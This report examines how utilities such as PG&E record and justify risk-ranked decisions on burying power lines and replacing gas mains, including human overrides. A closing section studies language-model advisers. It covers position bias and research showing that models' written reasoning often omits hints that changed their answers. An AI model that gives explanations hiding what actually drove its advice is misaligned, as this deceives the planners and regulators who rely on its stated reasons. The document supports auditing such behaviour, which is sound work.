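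Discount rates and forecasts need the same treatment. A discount rate sets how much a future benefit is worth today, and therefore how much weight the safety of people in 2060 gets. Suppose a utility can afford to bury only one of two lines, and both would cost the same to bury. One serves a settled town, and burying it would remove $2.0 million of risk a year for 60 years. The other serves a growing suburb, where the benefit would be $1.0 million in the first year and rise by 3 percent a year as people build houses.

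| Value today ($ million) | Discount rate 2% | Discount rate 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Settled town | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Suburb, growing by 3% a year | 79.6 | 22.5 |
| Suburb, if growth stops now | 34.8 | 14.0 |

The suburb comes first in only one of the four combinations of rate and growth. Averaging them would give the town a 75 percent probability of ranking first, but that figure would only reflect how many cases were put in the table. A planner with a long record of past forecasts might reasonably attach probabilities to the growth rate. The discount rate is a decision rather than a forecast, so the useful record is the table itself, with a note of which cell the company acted on and why. The company can still use the draws to calculate the probability of the ranking within each cell.

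California already requires part of this. Utilities must report their ratios under three discount rates, one based on their cost of capital, one on society's valuation of the future and a hybrid of the two, and each utility may choose which to act on. The Public Advocates Office objects that two identical projects can then get different ratios because different companies own them. TURN asked PG&E, Southern California Edison and SDG&E for a spreadsheet example of the whole calculation. None of them supplied one in their second set of answers titled *SB-884 Resolution SPD-37 Joint IOU* (2026), and PG&E said an example was premature and could cause confusion.

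### From E3's advice to the uncertainty factor

E3 advised stabilising the results of PG&E's model by building uncertainty into them. For example, suppose a new version lowers A's score from 1.00 to 0.80 and leaves B at 0.81. A plain list would swap the two lines. With the errors correlated at 0.8, the probability that A is riskier falls from 0.75 to 0.48, which a planner would read as a change from "probably A" to "hard to say". A utility that planned from the probabilities could leave a project in the queue until a new version clearly showed that another should replace it.

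A utility has to measure the uncertainty in its risk scores before it can record that uncertainty. The utilities argue that adding up pixel scores over a whole segment reduces it, and the Public Advocates Office answers that they have never quantified the uncertainty in the pixels. How much adding up helps depends on how correlated the pixel errors are. For a segment that crosses 100 equally risky pixels, each scored with an error of 50 percent, the error in the total is 5 percent if the pixel errors are independent and 45 percent if they are correlated at 0.8.

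The utilities have proposed a single percentage instead. PG&E, Southern California Edison and SDG&E's *Joint Application of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2026), filed on 9 February for the ten-year undergrounding plans under Senate Bill 884, calls it an "estimate uncertainty factor". Their answers to the Public Advocates Office give the formula. The company will consider burying a line if

(1 − 0.30) × ratio for the overhead measure ≤ ratio for burying

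If insulated wire with fast safety settings returns $6.00 per dollar, burying the line can still be chosen if it returns at least $4.20. The overhead measure's ratio can therefore be up to 43 percent higher than burying's without ruling burying out. PG&E previously used 50 percent, which allowed the overhead ratio to be up to twice as high, if the formula was the same.

Passing the test only leads to a closer review. The companies check conditions they say their models represent poorly: escape routes, trees that could fall on the line, and safety shutoffs that affect only part of a segment. PG&E sends specialists, generally retired firefighters, to assess the roads. The companies may choose a burial project at this stage because an overhead pole might fall and block the only way out.

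The 30 percent figure is the upper end of an accuracy range, from 20 percent below to 30 percent above, that cost engineers use for one class of construction estimate. The application calls it Class 3, and PG&E's later answer calls it Class 4, which normally means a rougher estimate. More importantly, PG&E applies the range to benefits instead of costs, so it uses a rule of thumb about construction costs to represent the error in a wildfire model. The factor also works in only one direction, since an overhead measure that falls slightly short of burying the lines gets no similar allowance.

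Much of the wildfire model's uncertainty cancels out in this comparison because both ratios use the same estimate of the line's risk. With the earlier figures for segment A, the ratio for burying is 34 percent of the ratio for insulated wire whether A's risk is worth $50 million or $200 million. Burying would match insulated wire only if insulated wire removed less than 23 percent of the risk.

Anything that the two measures handle differently doesn't cancel. A big enough tree can break an insulated wire, and a fallen pole can trap people. The companies therefore have good reason to examine those conditions line by line, but little reason to apply one percentage everywhere. Escape routes could also be counted twice, because the application says the models don't capture them directly, but version 4 of PG&E's model adjusts for them coarsely.

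An accounting choice can also determine whether a project meets the threshold. Buried lines need less maintenance, and the utilities subtract the savings from the cost, while the commission's staff and the Public Advocates Office would add them to the benefits. Suppose burying a line costs $40 million, removes $98 million of risk and saves $10 million in maintenance, while an overhead measure costs $20 million, removes $79 million of risk and saves $1 million. If the savings are added to the benefits, the benefit-cost ratios are 2.7 for burying and 4.0 for the overhead measure, so burying has 67.5 percent of the alternative's ratio and fails the test. If the savings are subtracted from the cost, the ratios are 3.3 and 4.2, and burying passes at 79 percent.

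### The dispute so far

The Public Advocates Office asked the commission to reject the factor. In its brief of 7 August, the office points out that the utilities have described the factor as an allowance for uncertainty, an adjustment for relative performance, a way to reflect the remaining doubts about overhead measures and a recognition that buried lines last. Each of those would need its own evidence. The office says that because the factor is uniform, it favours burying lines without showing that any given project is worth the money. It argues that the utilities in effect want the commission to "give them credit for not properly understanding the risks". As a fallback, the office would accept 15 percent, provided that the utilities also had to show that burying has greater net benefits than the alternative.

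Another objection was that the factor would be "a standing license" to favour burying lines. PG&E, Southern California Edison and SDG&E's *Joint Reply of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2026) attributes this objection to TURN, but its footnote cites a protest by the Energy Producers and Users Coalition, which probably made it. TURN did argue against such a margin in PG&E's rate case, where it called the company's decision tree biased. The utilities respond that they won't automatically choose burying, and that the commission's rules let them consider modelling limitations and uncertainty when selecting a measure.

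That last point is correct, but the office's criticism still holds. A rule can allow a company to consider uncertainty without excusing it from measuring that uncertainty. The utilities' argument would be strongest if they replaced the flat percentage with an estimate for each line, based on how many trees could break the wire and how many people depend on one road. A reviewer could then check those figures against conditions along the line.

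The California Public Utilities Commission's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) scheduled a proposed decision for October and a vote for 19 November 2026. The factor was still in dispute when the parties filed their last briefs in early September. A proposed decision on Senate Bill 884 would cut the number of eligible miles, which PG&E has criticised. That cut would probably affect the final list more than the difference between 30 and 15 percent.

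For now, the threshold applied to a project depends on the date and the proceeding. In May 2026, a PG&E witness in the rate case was still explaining a 50 percent threshold, three months after the company told the commission in the undergrounding case that it had moved to 30 percent. A burial project whose ratio is 40 percent below the overhead ratio passes the first test and fails the second, so its file has to show which one the planners used.

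## What people changed between the ranking and the decision

A project's file can contain the right scores, model version and threshold and still not explain why the project went ahead, because people may depart from the ranking after the model has finished, and the scores don't record their reasons. The trail therefore needs an entry for every override, meaning any human change to the model's order or departure from it.

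### From a ranking to a list of projects

Between the ranking and the first day of digging, a line-burying programme usually goes through several steps, and each can change the order:

- Expert review: engineers and fire specialists compare the list with what they know about the roads, trees and equipment.
- Grouping: planners combine neighbouring jobs so that a crew doesn't have to come back to the same road two years later.
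- Permits and land rights: a project waits for a landowner, a county or a federal agency.
- Crews and materials: a region may have more approved work than people to do it.
- Budget: somebody draws the cutoff, and may split a project to fit under it.
- Management approval: executives sign the list, sometimes after adding or removing a project.

In the invented example below, the company can afford to bury 20 miles. Under the ranking, it would bury B, L and A, which total exactly 20 miles.

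| Segment | Miles | Risk per mile | Model's rank | On the final list? | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 0.135 | 1 | Yes | |
| L | 4 | 0.120 | 2 | No | River permit not expected until 2029 |
| A | 10 | 0.100 | 3 | No | No crew free in that county until 2028 |
| M | 5 | 0.060 | 4 | Yes | Only one road out for residents |
| N | 9 | 0.020 | 5 | Yes | Same road as B, so one crew can do both |

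The final list is B, M and N, which also total 20 miles. A sensible manager could defend each of the four changes. Together they lower the programme's risk reduction from 2.29 to 1.29. Nobody in the company may have noticed this, because a different person made each change. Replaying the model would reproduce the original ranking exactly but account for only one of the three chosen projects.

### What an override record needs

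The record should include the model's ranking, the final ranking, who made each change, the reason they gave at the time, and the evidence for it. The company should make a separate entry for each change at each step. If it stores only the first and last lists, a reviewer can see that L dropped out, but not whether a permit office or a vice-president removed it.

The reason for a change has to be specific enough to check. "Operational constraints" could describe all four changes in the table, whereas "River permit, agency's letter of 4 May 2027 gives 2029 as the earliest date" describes only one, and a reviewer can ask for the letter. Recording how much modelled risk reduction the change gives up also helps, since a reason that justifies losing 0.02 may not justify losing 1.00.

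Some changes happen without a decision. Suppose the managers approve L for 2027 and the permit arrives three years late. By 2030 the company has buried N but not L, although no one preferred N. So the record should also compare the order in which the company approved projects with the order in which it finished them, and note the cause of each long delay.

### The 584 miles

In PG&E's 2027 rate case, the regulator had the ranking and the outcome but had to argue about the steps between them. In testimony for TURN, Borden compared the lines PG&E had buried since 2020 with the scores from the model version PG&E used to choose them. PG&E chose 584 of those miles with version 2 and 192 with version 3. Under this method, PG&E can't use a later model change to explain a mismatch between its choices and the ranking, because a line chosen with version 2 keeps its version 2 score even if version 3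 rated it differently.

Borden's tenths are tenths of total risk. To build them, one sorts the segments from the highest score down, adds up the scores, and starts a new group each time the sum reaches another 10 percent of the total. The charts in Borden's testimony give these figures:

| Tenth of total risk | Miles buried, chosen with version 2 | Miles buried, chosen with version 3 |
|---|---|---|
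| 1 (highest scores) | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 44 | 61 |
| 3 | 21 | 23 |
| 4 | 73 | 6 |
| 5 | 72 | 0 |
| 6 | 63 | 17 |
| 7 | 17 | 18 |
| 8 | 21 | 0 |
| 9 | 52 | 0 |
| 10 (lowest scores) | 145 | 0 |

Of the 584 miles, 75 were in the top tenth by risk and 145 were in the bottom tenth. The testimony also puts 371 miles, or 64 percent, in the bottom half, but the five lowest tenths in its own chart add up to 298 miles, or 51 percent. The six lowest add up to roughly 371. Half is still a large share for a programme PG&E calls its preferred solution in the highest-risk areas.

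The sources give two figures for the size of the top tenth. The testimony gives 600 miles. *PG&E's Undergrounding Program Benefits Shareholders More Than It Reduces Wildfire Risk*, an article from Synapse Energy, the consultancy where Borden works, gives 681. In April 2026 Borden reported that PG&E had buried 13 percent of the top tenth, which fits 75 miles out of 600. In May Borden corrected a calculation error and changed the share to 11 percent, which fits 75 out of 681. The testimony's text kept the old mileage, so 681 is the better figure. All 584 miles would have fitted inside the top tenth at either size.

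The same correction made the version 3 result confusing. The original text correctly put 35 percent of the 192 miles (67 miles) in the top tenth. The corrected text gives 14 percent, which is the share of the top tenth's miles that PG&E buried. A reader who compares the two editions could conclude that PG&E's choices looked much worse after the correction, although the 67 miles had not changed.

### How bad is the mismatch?

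It is useful to compare PG&E's choice of miles with a random one, though neither side does so. PG&E has about 25,500 miles of distribution line in areas of high fire risk, according to Synapse Energy. If version 2 covered all of them, 584 miles picked at random would have included about 16 from the top tenth of risk. PG&E picked 75, nearly five times as many, so the ranking, or something that agreed with it, had some influence. The bottom tenth of risk contains between 6,000 and 10,000 miles, because each low-risk mile adds little to the total. A random choice would have put roughly 130 to 220 of the 584 miles there. PG&E put 145 there, so the ranking had almost no influence at that end.

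Borden calls the version 3 results "slightly improved", which understates the change. TURN wants the commission to limit burying power lines to the top 30 percent of risk. Of the miles chosen with version 2, 24 percent would have met that limit, compared with 79 percent of those chosen with version 3. The change is large, although the 192 miles chosen with version 3 are a smaller sample and may be the ones that were quickest to build.

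The testimony gives two explanations for the mismatch. PG&E may face limits in how it can scope projects, or it may have put meeting mileage targets ahead of removing risk. Borden thinks some combination of the two is likely. The history gives the second explanation some support. In the previous rate case, the commission approved 1,230 miles for 2023 to 2026, expecting this to let PG&E bury the riskiest 984 overhead miles on its system. TURN had already warned that a company behind schedule might build where construction was fastest. PG&E did fall behind. Borden calculates a shortfall of 191 miles by the end of 2026, or 124 if PG&E reaches the 400 miles its rebuttal testimony forecasts for that year.

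None of this shows why PG&E buried any particular line. Finished miles are a biased sample of planned ones, because an easy project in the bottom tenth can be complete while a difficult one in the top tenth is still waiting for a permit. The charts would look the same whether planners ignored the model or followed it but hit delays on the hardest lines.

### PG&E's side

PG&E instead defines the top 20 percent by the number of segments, so in a list of 1,000, it is the 200 highest-ranked segments, whatever their scores. Borden expected PG&E to defend itself with this definition and calls it absurd and misleading. PG&E's top 20 percent holds 70 percent of the risk under version 2 and 97 percent under version 3.

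The two definitions can classify the same segment very differently. For example, ten invented segments might have risks of 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 100. The second segment is in the top 20 percent by count, but Borden's method puts it in the bottom half of risk because the first segment already accounts for the top half. Both labels are correct, but a town beside that line could hear "top 20 percent" without learning that the segment has less than half the risk of the first, or "bottom half" without learning that it is the second most dangerous of the ten.

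PG&E also sorts its segments into 25 groups of its own, and 361 of the 584 miles were in the five highest. Most of the 584 miles were also in the bottom half of risk, so dozens of miles were in both. An override record should store the score and the position on the list, and leave labels such as "highest groups" or "bottom half" to whoever argues from them.

PG&E also explains some of its choices by a rule that comes before the ranking. When a wildfire destroys a line, PG&E may rebuild it underground, and it told TURN that it has put this work ahead of preventive hardening since 2018. Borden objects that the commission approved the 1,230 miles for prevention, and subtracts close to 100 rebuilt miles from PG&E's total. Burying a line that has to be replaced anyway can be reasonable, even if the model gives it a low score. But a reviewer has to be able to separate the miles buried because the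 old line burned down from the miles where a planner passed over a more dangerous line.

In *Results* (2025), an October press release, PG&E announced that it had buried 1,000 miles of line in high fire-risk areas and that all its hardening work since 2023 had permanently removed 8.4 percent of the system's ignition risk. These figures may well be right, but they don't answer Borden, since a line can be in a high-risk area and still rank near the bottom for that area. Ignition risk also leaves out how much harm a fire would do, which is much of what the ranking is for.

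A newer version of the model could better justify some projects. Borden quotes the state's wildfire safety agency, which saw "no observable correlation" between the scores of versions 2 and 3. A planner who kept a project with a low version 2 score because it scored high in version 3 may have chosen well. That choice would still override the first ranking and need an entry with the date and the new score.

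### What the commission could have decided

TURN asks the commission to approve no customer money for burying lines in 2027, and PG&E asks for $932 million. With only totals to go on, it is hard for a commission to do anything except pick a number between them. Override records would let it split the miles by reason. Suppose, as an illustration, that the 298 miles in the bottom half divided like this:

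| Recorded reason | Miles | What the commission could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt after a fire | 90 | Do these miles count towards the approved total? |
| Grouped with a riskier line | 110 | How many miles of risky line came with them? |
| Only one escape road | 38 | Did somebody inspect the road, and when? |
| Permits were quick | 60 | Why was a riskier line not ready? |

The last row costs $180 million at Borden's figure of $3 million a mile. The commission could refuse that amount, accept the 38 miles, and question the grouping if PG&E had buried three safe miles for each dangerous one. The records could equally clear the company. If most of the entries showed blocked permits on high-scoring lines, it would be sensible to help with permits, and cutting the budget would not improve safety.

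Such records would have had to start early. Version 2 dates from 2021, when PG&E kept no formal record of how the model changed its plans. Staff can try to reconstruct the reasons now, but an explanation written in 2026 for a choice made in 2021 will tend to reflect what people are arguing in 2026.

### Gas pipes, where the model didn't set the mileage

In the same rate case, Awan (2026) argues in *Prepared Testimony of Jalal Awan*, also for TURN, that a ranking existed but PG&E's forecast for replacing old gas mains did not use it at all. PG&E wants to replace 139 miles of pre-1985 plastic pipe, 25 miles of pre-1941 steel pipe and 30 miles of other mains a year. Spending on the three programmes would rise from $499 million in 2023 to $885 million in 2027.

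PG&E has a risk model for its gas network, called RiskFinder. It has also used its risk programme to analyse 3,545 possible replacement jobs, which cover nearly 50,000 pipe segments and 2,168 miles, or about eleven years of work at 194 miles a year. According to Awan, a witness, PG&E acknowledged that none of these jobs is in its forecast. Awan adds that the model rates steel as riskier per mile than plastic, while the forecast is mostly plastic. Awan also says that 93 percent of the documented risk in the old plastic pipe comes from pipe installed between 1967 and 1971, which is about 2 percent of the total.

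In its opening testimony, PG&E acknowledges that parties in earlier cases criticised it for not naming most of the segments it will replace and suggested treating the oldest pipe separately. But PG&E believes that limiting the programmes by installation year and leak rate would break the federal rules on managing the risks of gas distribution pipes. Awan replies that those rules require a company to identify threats, rank the risks and act on them, which is an argument for using the ranking.

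Awan's argument fits the text that both sides quote better than PG&E's does, because a duty to address risk doesn't obviously forbid a company from starting with the worst pipe. But PG&E could also defend its pace by citing the commission's own earlier decision. In the previous rate case, PG&E asked to replace an average of 178 miles of plastic pipe a year, and TURN's expert proposed about 60. The commission rejected both and kept the existing pace of 139 miles as "a balanced approach". It isn't strange for PG&E to continue at a pace its regulator chose, but the commission might reasonably expect a new argument four years later, particularly after it allowed Southern California Gas only $14.3 million for 2024 to replace its oldest plastic pipe, when that company had asked for $232 million a year.

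TURN's alternative, like PG&E's plan, depends partly on a judgement about how much old pipe is tolerable. PG&E reports a benefit of about 3 cents for each dollar it spends on replacing plastic pipe. Unless replacing the worst pipes brings far more benefit per dollar than average, a rule based on that ratio alone would support neither PG&E's 139 miles nor the 85 that Awan recommends.

The dispute also confuses the decision about how many miles to replace each year with the decision about which miles to replace first. RiskFinder may have had no part in the first and still guide the second when crews pick next year's streets. A decision trail should therefore have an entry for each. If the model did not influence the total, the entry for the total should state what did, for example "pace carried over from the 2023 decision". Otherwise, residents who hear that a utility "uses a risk model" for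 its pipes will assume that the model decided how much work to do.

### Do people improve on the ranking?

Experiments in other fields suggest that planners' changes vary in quality, which makes override records more important. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people, presumably because people had trouble telling when to defer to the AI.

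Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, analysed a trial in Wisconsin that randomised whether a judge saw a risk score before setting bail in real cases. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. In hiring, the evidence favours the model. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that gave applicants a job test and let managers overrule it. Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner, which suggests they were not acting on useful information that the test had missed.

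A utility planner is perhaps closer to the judge than to the hiring manager. The planner can know that a road is a dead end, which PG&E's model captures only coarsely. But planners get little feedback, because most lines never start a fire whatever anyone decides.

A utility could run the hiring test on its own planners' overrides. Burying a line takes years, so the lines planners moved up or down all stay overhead for several seasons after the decision. If the planners knew something the model didn't, the lines they moved up should have more outages than the model predicted, and the lines they moved down should have fewer. The test needs only the override record and ordinary outage reports. It works for overrides about the condition of the line, but not for those about escape routes, where the planner's claim is about the harm a fire would do and an inspector has to judge the road itself.

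### Do written reasons help?

From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail, with release as the default for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason, and a few words were enough. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed their practice at first, then drifted back to their old habits despite having to give reasons. This is unsurprising if the same short phrase will do for every case.

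In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments on accountability and found that it makes people think more carefully only when they know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it. The audience must also be well informed and interested in how they reached the decision, and its views must be unknown to them. People who have already committed themselves mostly use the explanation to defend what they did. A reason that a planner writes after the list is final, for a manager whose preference everyone knows, meets almost none of these conditions.

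An engineer could write an assessment of a line before seeing its rank, and the software could store it with the date. The engineer would then see the model's ranking and record any proposed change. Comparing the two notes would show whether a concern, such as one about a road, existed beforehand or appeared once someone wanted the project. A reviewer from another department who had no part in drawing up the list could read a sample of the notes.

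A rule that requires reasons only for overrides makes it easier to agree with the model. A tired planner with 300 segments to check will find it quicker to accept a doubtful rank than to fill in a form, and the record will then show no disagreement with the model. A utility can reduce this problem by asking planners for a short written reason on a random sample of the segments whose rank they didn't change. If they write only "agree with model", the expert review has stopped adding anything.

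## When the adviser is a language model

A language model may choose a project partly because the prompt listed it second, whereas a numerical model gives a power line the same score wherever the line appears in the input file, apart from rounding. When a planner asks a language model to compare projects, the decision trail therefore needs the exact wording of the question, everything the model read, and a check on how easily the answer changes.

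### Summaries, searches and a little ranking

Most documented uses do not involve ranking projects. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) balances electricity supply and demand for 80 percent of the state and assesses hundreds of equipment outages a day. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes CAISO's trial of Genie, a set of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps). One agent extracts keywords from outage requests, another finds similar past outages, and others write nightly summaries. In mid-2025, operators were still testing the agents one at a time.

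Genie can also rank hundreds of documents and pick the three most relevant to a request, and a busy operator may never open the rest. A vice-president at the vendor, Open Access Technology International, told Latitude Media that "we're not really doing predictions here", but the ranking can still influence what the operator reads.

Duke Energy uses AI agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to help study whether new power plants can connect to its grid. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that, according to AWS, data preparation time fell from about two weeks to hours. The agents prepare the data and run the studies, while conventional simulation software does the calculations and engineers make the decisions. The simulation results are easier to check than a comparison the model makes itself, because a reviewer can rerun the simulation.

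Two control-room tools come closer to ranking. EPRI (2026), the electric industry's research institute, offers a test version of aLLarMa, which identifies and prioritises alarms and answers questions about them in plain English. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from a US national laboratory, presents eGridGPT, which gives recommendations to operators who can face 1,000 alarms an hour. Both descriptions come from the tools' developers and are not evidence that operators rely on the ranking.

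In *LLM-Based Community Surveys for Operational Decision Making in Interconnected Utility Infrastructures*, Okeukwu-Ogbonnaya, Amatapu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 play 200 residents after an imaginary disaster. Each simulated resident chose between pairs of power and water repairs, and a second program turned the choices into a ranking of nine repairs. The researchers call the method a proof of concept and plan to compare it with surveys of real people.

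There is very little public evidence that any utility lets a language model rank its capital projects. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to prioritise maintenance, but numerical models also do this, so the AI may not be a language model. The most likely use is probably informal, such as a planner pasting five project summaries into a chatbot and asking which one to move up. A language model's summary can also change a decision without ranking anything, for example by omitting that an area has only one escape road.

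### What to log

An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct "what an AI system read, what it did and why". A log can record quite completely what the system read and did, but the reasons are harder to record.

| What to keep | What a reviewer can find in it |
|---|---|
| System prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation | A built-in preference, such as "favour permanent solutions" |
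| User prompt, word for word | The question, and the order of the options |
| Retrieved documents, with versions and the search that found them | Whether the model read the current inspection report or an old one |
| Tool calls, meaning requests the model sent to other programs, with the replies | Which figures it looked up |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | How much the answer could vary by chance |
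| Model identifier, with its date | Which model answered |
| Every draft, including rejected ones, and every human edit | Whether somebody kept asking until the answer suited them |

Retrieval needs the most care. Many systems search a document store and paste the best-matching passages into the prompt. If the store holds inspection reports on segment A from 2025 and 2027 and the search returns only the older one, the model can summarise it accurately and still mislead the planner. Nakrani's library ties each retrieved passage to a hash of its contents. The hash proves which text the model received, but the utility must also keep the text itself. Moghaddam's design also stores the search settings and accepts evidence only from approved sources.

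The measure an agent requests in a tool call can decide a comparison. Suppose an agent compares the fire risk of power line segments A and B, where A has the higher total risk and B has the higher risk per mile. The agent's final answer may be only that one segment "has the higher risk score", without naming the measure.

The log should include rejected drafts, just as it should include repeated runs of a numerical model, because a planner could ask five times and keep only the answer that suits. Moghaddam's published algorithm would lose some of these drafts, because it tries again when a draft fails the automatic checks and creates a provenance record only for a draft that passes. A utility that copied the design should log the failed drafts too.

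Even with 150 kilobytes of retrieved text per comparison, 2,000 comparisons would need only 300 megabytes of storage. The log should hold each answer in full, because the same prompt can produce a different answer next time and vendors retire models.

The industry is working on shared templates. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes SAFERai.power, a project whose founding members include PG&E and Duke Energy. The project plans "evidence packages" in which vendors and utilities document the risks of an AI system. These would help a utility decide whether to use a system, but each decision made with it would still need its own log.

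### How the order of the options changes the answer

*BayesJudge* (2026) reports a test in which three language models judged pairs of texts, seeing each pair in both orders. The order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. In 794 of these, the model picked whichever text came second both times, and in only one did it pick whichever came first both times. The order changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 329 pairs, of which 273 favoured the second position and 27 the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict changed on 142 pairs, and it leaned much less towards the second position, with 68 favouring the second and 38 the first.

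With long lists, the bias can go the other way. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' choices moved towards the start of the list as the number of options grew, although the right answers were spread evenly. Reversing the numbering of the options did not remove the effect. If a utility lists forty water mains alphabetically, a model could therefore favour Mill Street over Park Road because it comes earlier in the list.

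Scoring each project separately does not solve the problem, because the prompt still lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared text rankings based on scores from a prompt with one fixed order with rankings based on scores balanced over different orders. GPT-OSS-120B was the least biased model tested and had little bias on average, but its individual scores still moved enough to change the top-ranked text in 21 to 38 percent of cases.

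*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) reports a compatible result for programs that reorder recommendations. Giving every position in the list equal exposure did not necessarily make the rankings consistent. A vendor's assurance that its model has no position bias on average is therefore little evidence that order did not affect a particular comparison between two power lines.

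The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a literature survey, cites an experiment on maths problems in which words such as "more" and "less" pushed models towards the answer that matched the word. A model asked "Which line is more dangerous?" and then "Which line is less dangerous?" may therefore not give opposite answers. In the simulated disaster survey, rewording the prompt gave rankings with a correlation (Kendall's tau) between 0.39 and 0.72. For nine repairs, that means the new wording reversed between 5 and 11 of the 36 pairs. The top choices changed less, and the model tested, GPT-3.5, is old.

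The same survey notes that position bias is strongest when the options are similar in quality. This matters for a utility because the projects on either side of a budget cutoff are usually similar.

### A test to store with the decision

A utility can measure how the order of options affects the model's choices about the utility's own projects and keep the result with the decision. For every pair on the shortlist, it asks the model to choose, then asks again, swapping only the order of the two options. It also repeats the original question unchanged to see how often the answer varies by chance. The utility records the share of pairs for which the model chose the same option after the swap, alongside the share for which it did so after the unchanged repeat.

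*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used this design to test a model called JEV. Repeating 493 questions gave the same winner 98.6 percent of the time. Swapping the options changed the winner in 8.8 percent of pairs in one study and 8.5 percent in another, so chance accounts for only a small part of the changes. The paper contrasts JEV with language models, so a utility can use the same method but should not expect the same rates.

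In that test, JEV leaned towards the second option in one study and had almost no lean in the other, so a utility should repeat the test for each new set of projects. The swaps had little effect on the overall scores, which correlated at 0.982 between the two orders. The test may show that most of a list is stable and that only a few positions depend on the order in which the options are presented.

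For a disputed pair, the utility can ask the question many times. In the invented results below, it asked ten times in each order.

| Pair | Wins for the first-named segment when listed first | Wins when listed second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 19 of 20 |
| A and M | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 11 of 20 |
| L and A | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 11 of 20 |

The model prefers B to A in either order. The other two pairs have the same total, but for different reasons. The model has no steady preference between L and A, but its choice between A and M mostly depends on the order of the names, so a planner who asked only once would have decided the result by typing one name first. The utility should treat both pairs as ties, settle them by another method and log the method used.

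The test costs about $21 for a shortlist of 40 projects, assuming a price of $3 per million tokens. The shortlist has 780 pairs, which means 2,340 questions including the repeats, at 3,000 tokens each.

A list built from pairs can also contradict itself. If the model prefers B to L, L to A and A to B, no ranking of the three fits its answers. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend counting these circles with a formula from the 1940s. For n projects, where w is the number of comparisons a project won,

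circles = n(n − 1)(n − 2) ÷ 6 − the sum of w(w − 1) ÷ 2 over all projects

Suppose five projects win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. The formula gives 10 − (6 + 1 + 1) = 2 circles. Five projects can produce at most 5, so the consistency score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, where 1 means no circles. The top project beat all the others, so a utility with the budget for one project can rely on the list. The circles lie among the other four projects, and the order of those four depends partly on how the software resolves the contradictions.

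Pokharel and colleagues also compare the rankings from separate runs, since a model can avoid circles in every run and still produce different lists. They tested models on decisions about housing for homeless people and the order of treatment in emergency rooms. The Llama model always had the fewest circles, while the Qwen model gave the most consistent lists across runs. A utility that ran only one of the two checks could choose the wrong model for its purpose. Neither check can detect a perfectly consistent bias, such as always favouring wealthier districts.

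### Why a good reason may not be the real one

Suppose a planner asks whether to bury power line segment A or B first, and the model picks A and writes that an outage there is more likely to start a fire. The planner asks again with the names in the opposite order, and the model picks B and writes that B has more outages. Both reasons are true, and either would look sensible in a project file, but the choice changed only because the order of the names did.

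A language model produces its explanation the same way it produces other text, by predicting words that fit what came before, so the explanation need not match the calculation that led to the answer. A Shapley value at least measures something the model did, because it comes from running the model on changed inputs.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.2 that a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

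Things a planner would never think to look for can influence a language model's advice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found influences missing from their stated reasoning, such as how formal the writing was. If one district office writes polished project summaries and another sends hurried notes, a model may favour the first. A utility can test for this by rewriting a summary in another style, without changing the facts, and asking the model again.

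### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a company might hope to use it as the missing record of why the model gave its advice. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it could serve that purpose by putting hints into multiple-choice questions and looking at the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

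Young repeated the experiment on 12 newer or comparable models whose files anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and Young counted the hint as influential in those cases. Another language model judged that the reasoning had relied openly on the hint in 69.7 percent of them, with rates for single models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent.

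How often models mentioned a hint varied widely with the kind of hint, and the two kinds they mentioned least are similar to things a utility might well put in a prompt.

| Hint | Reasoning mentioned it | What it might look like at a utility |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | Last year's ranking among the retrieved documents |
| "An expert believes this answer" | 53.9% | A note that the chief engineer prefers burying B |
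| Answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | A column headed "approved" in a spreadsheet |

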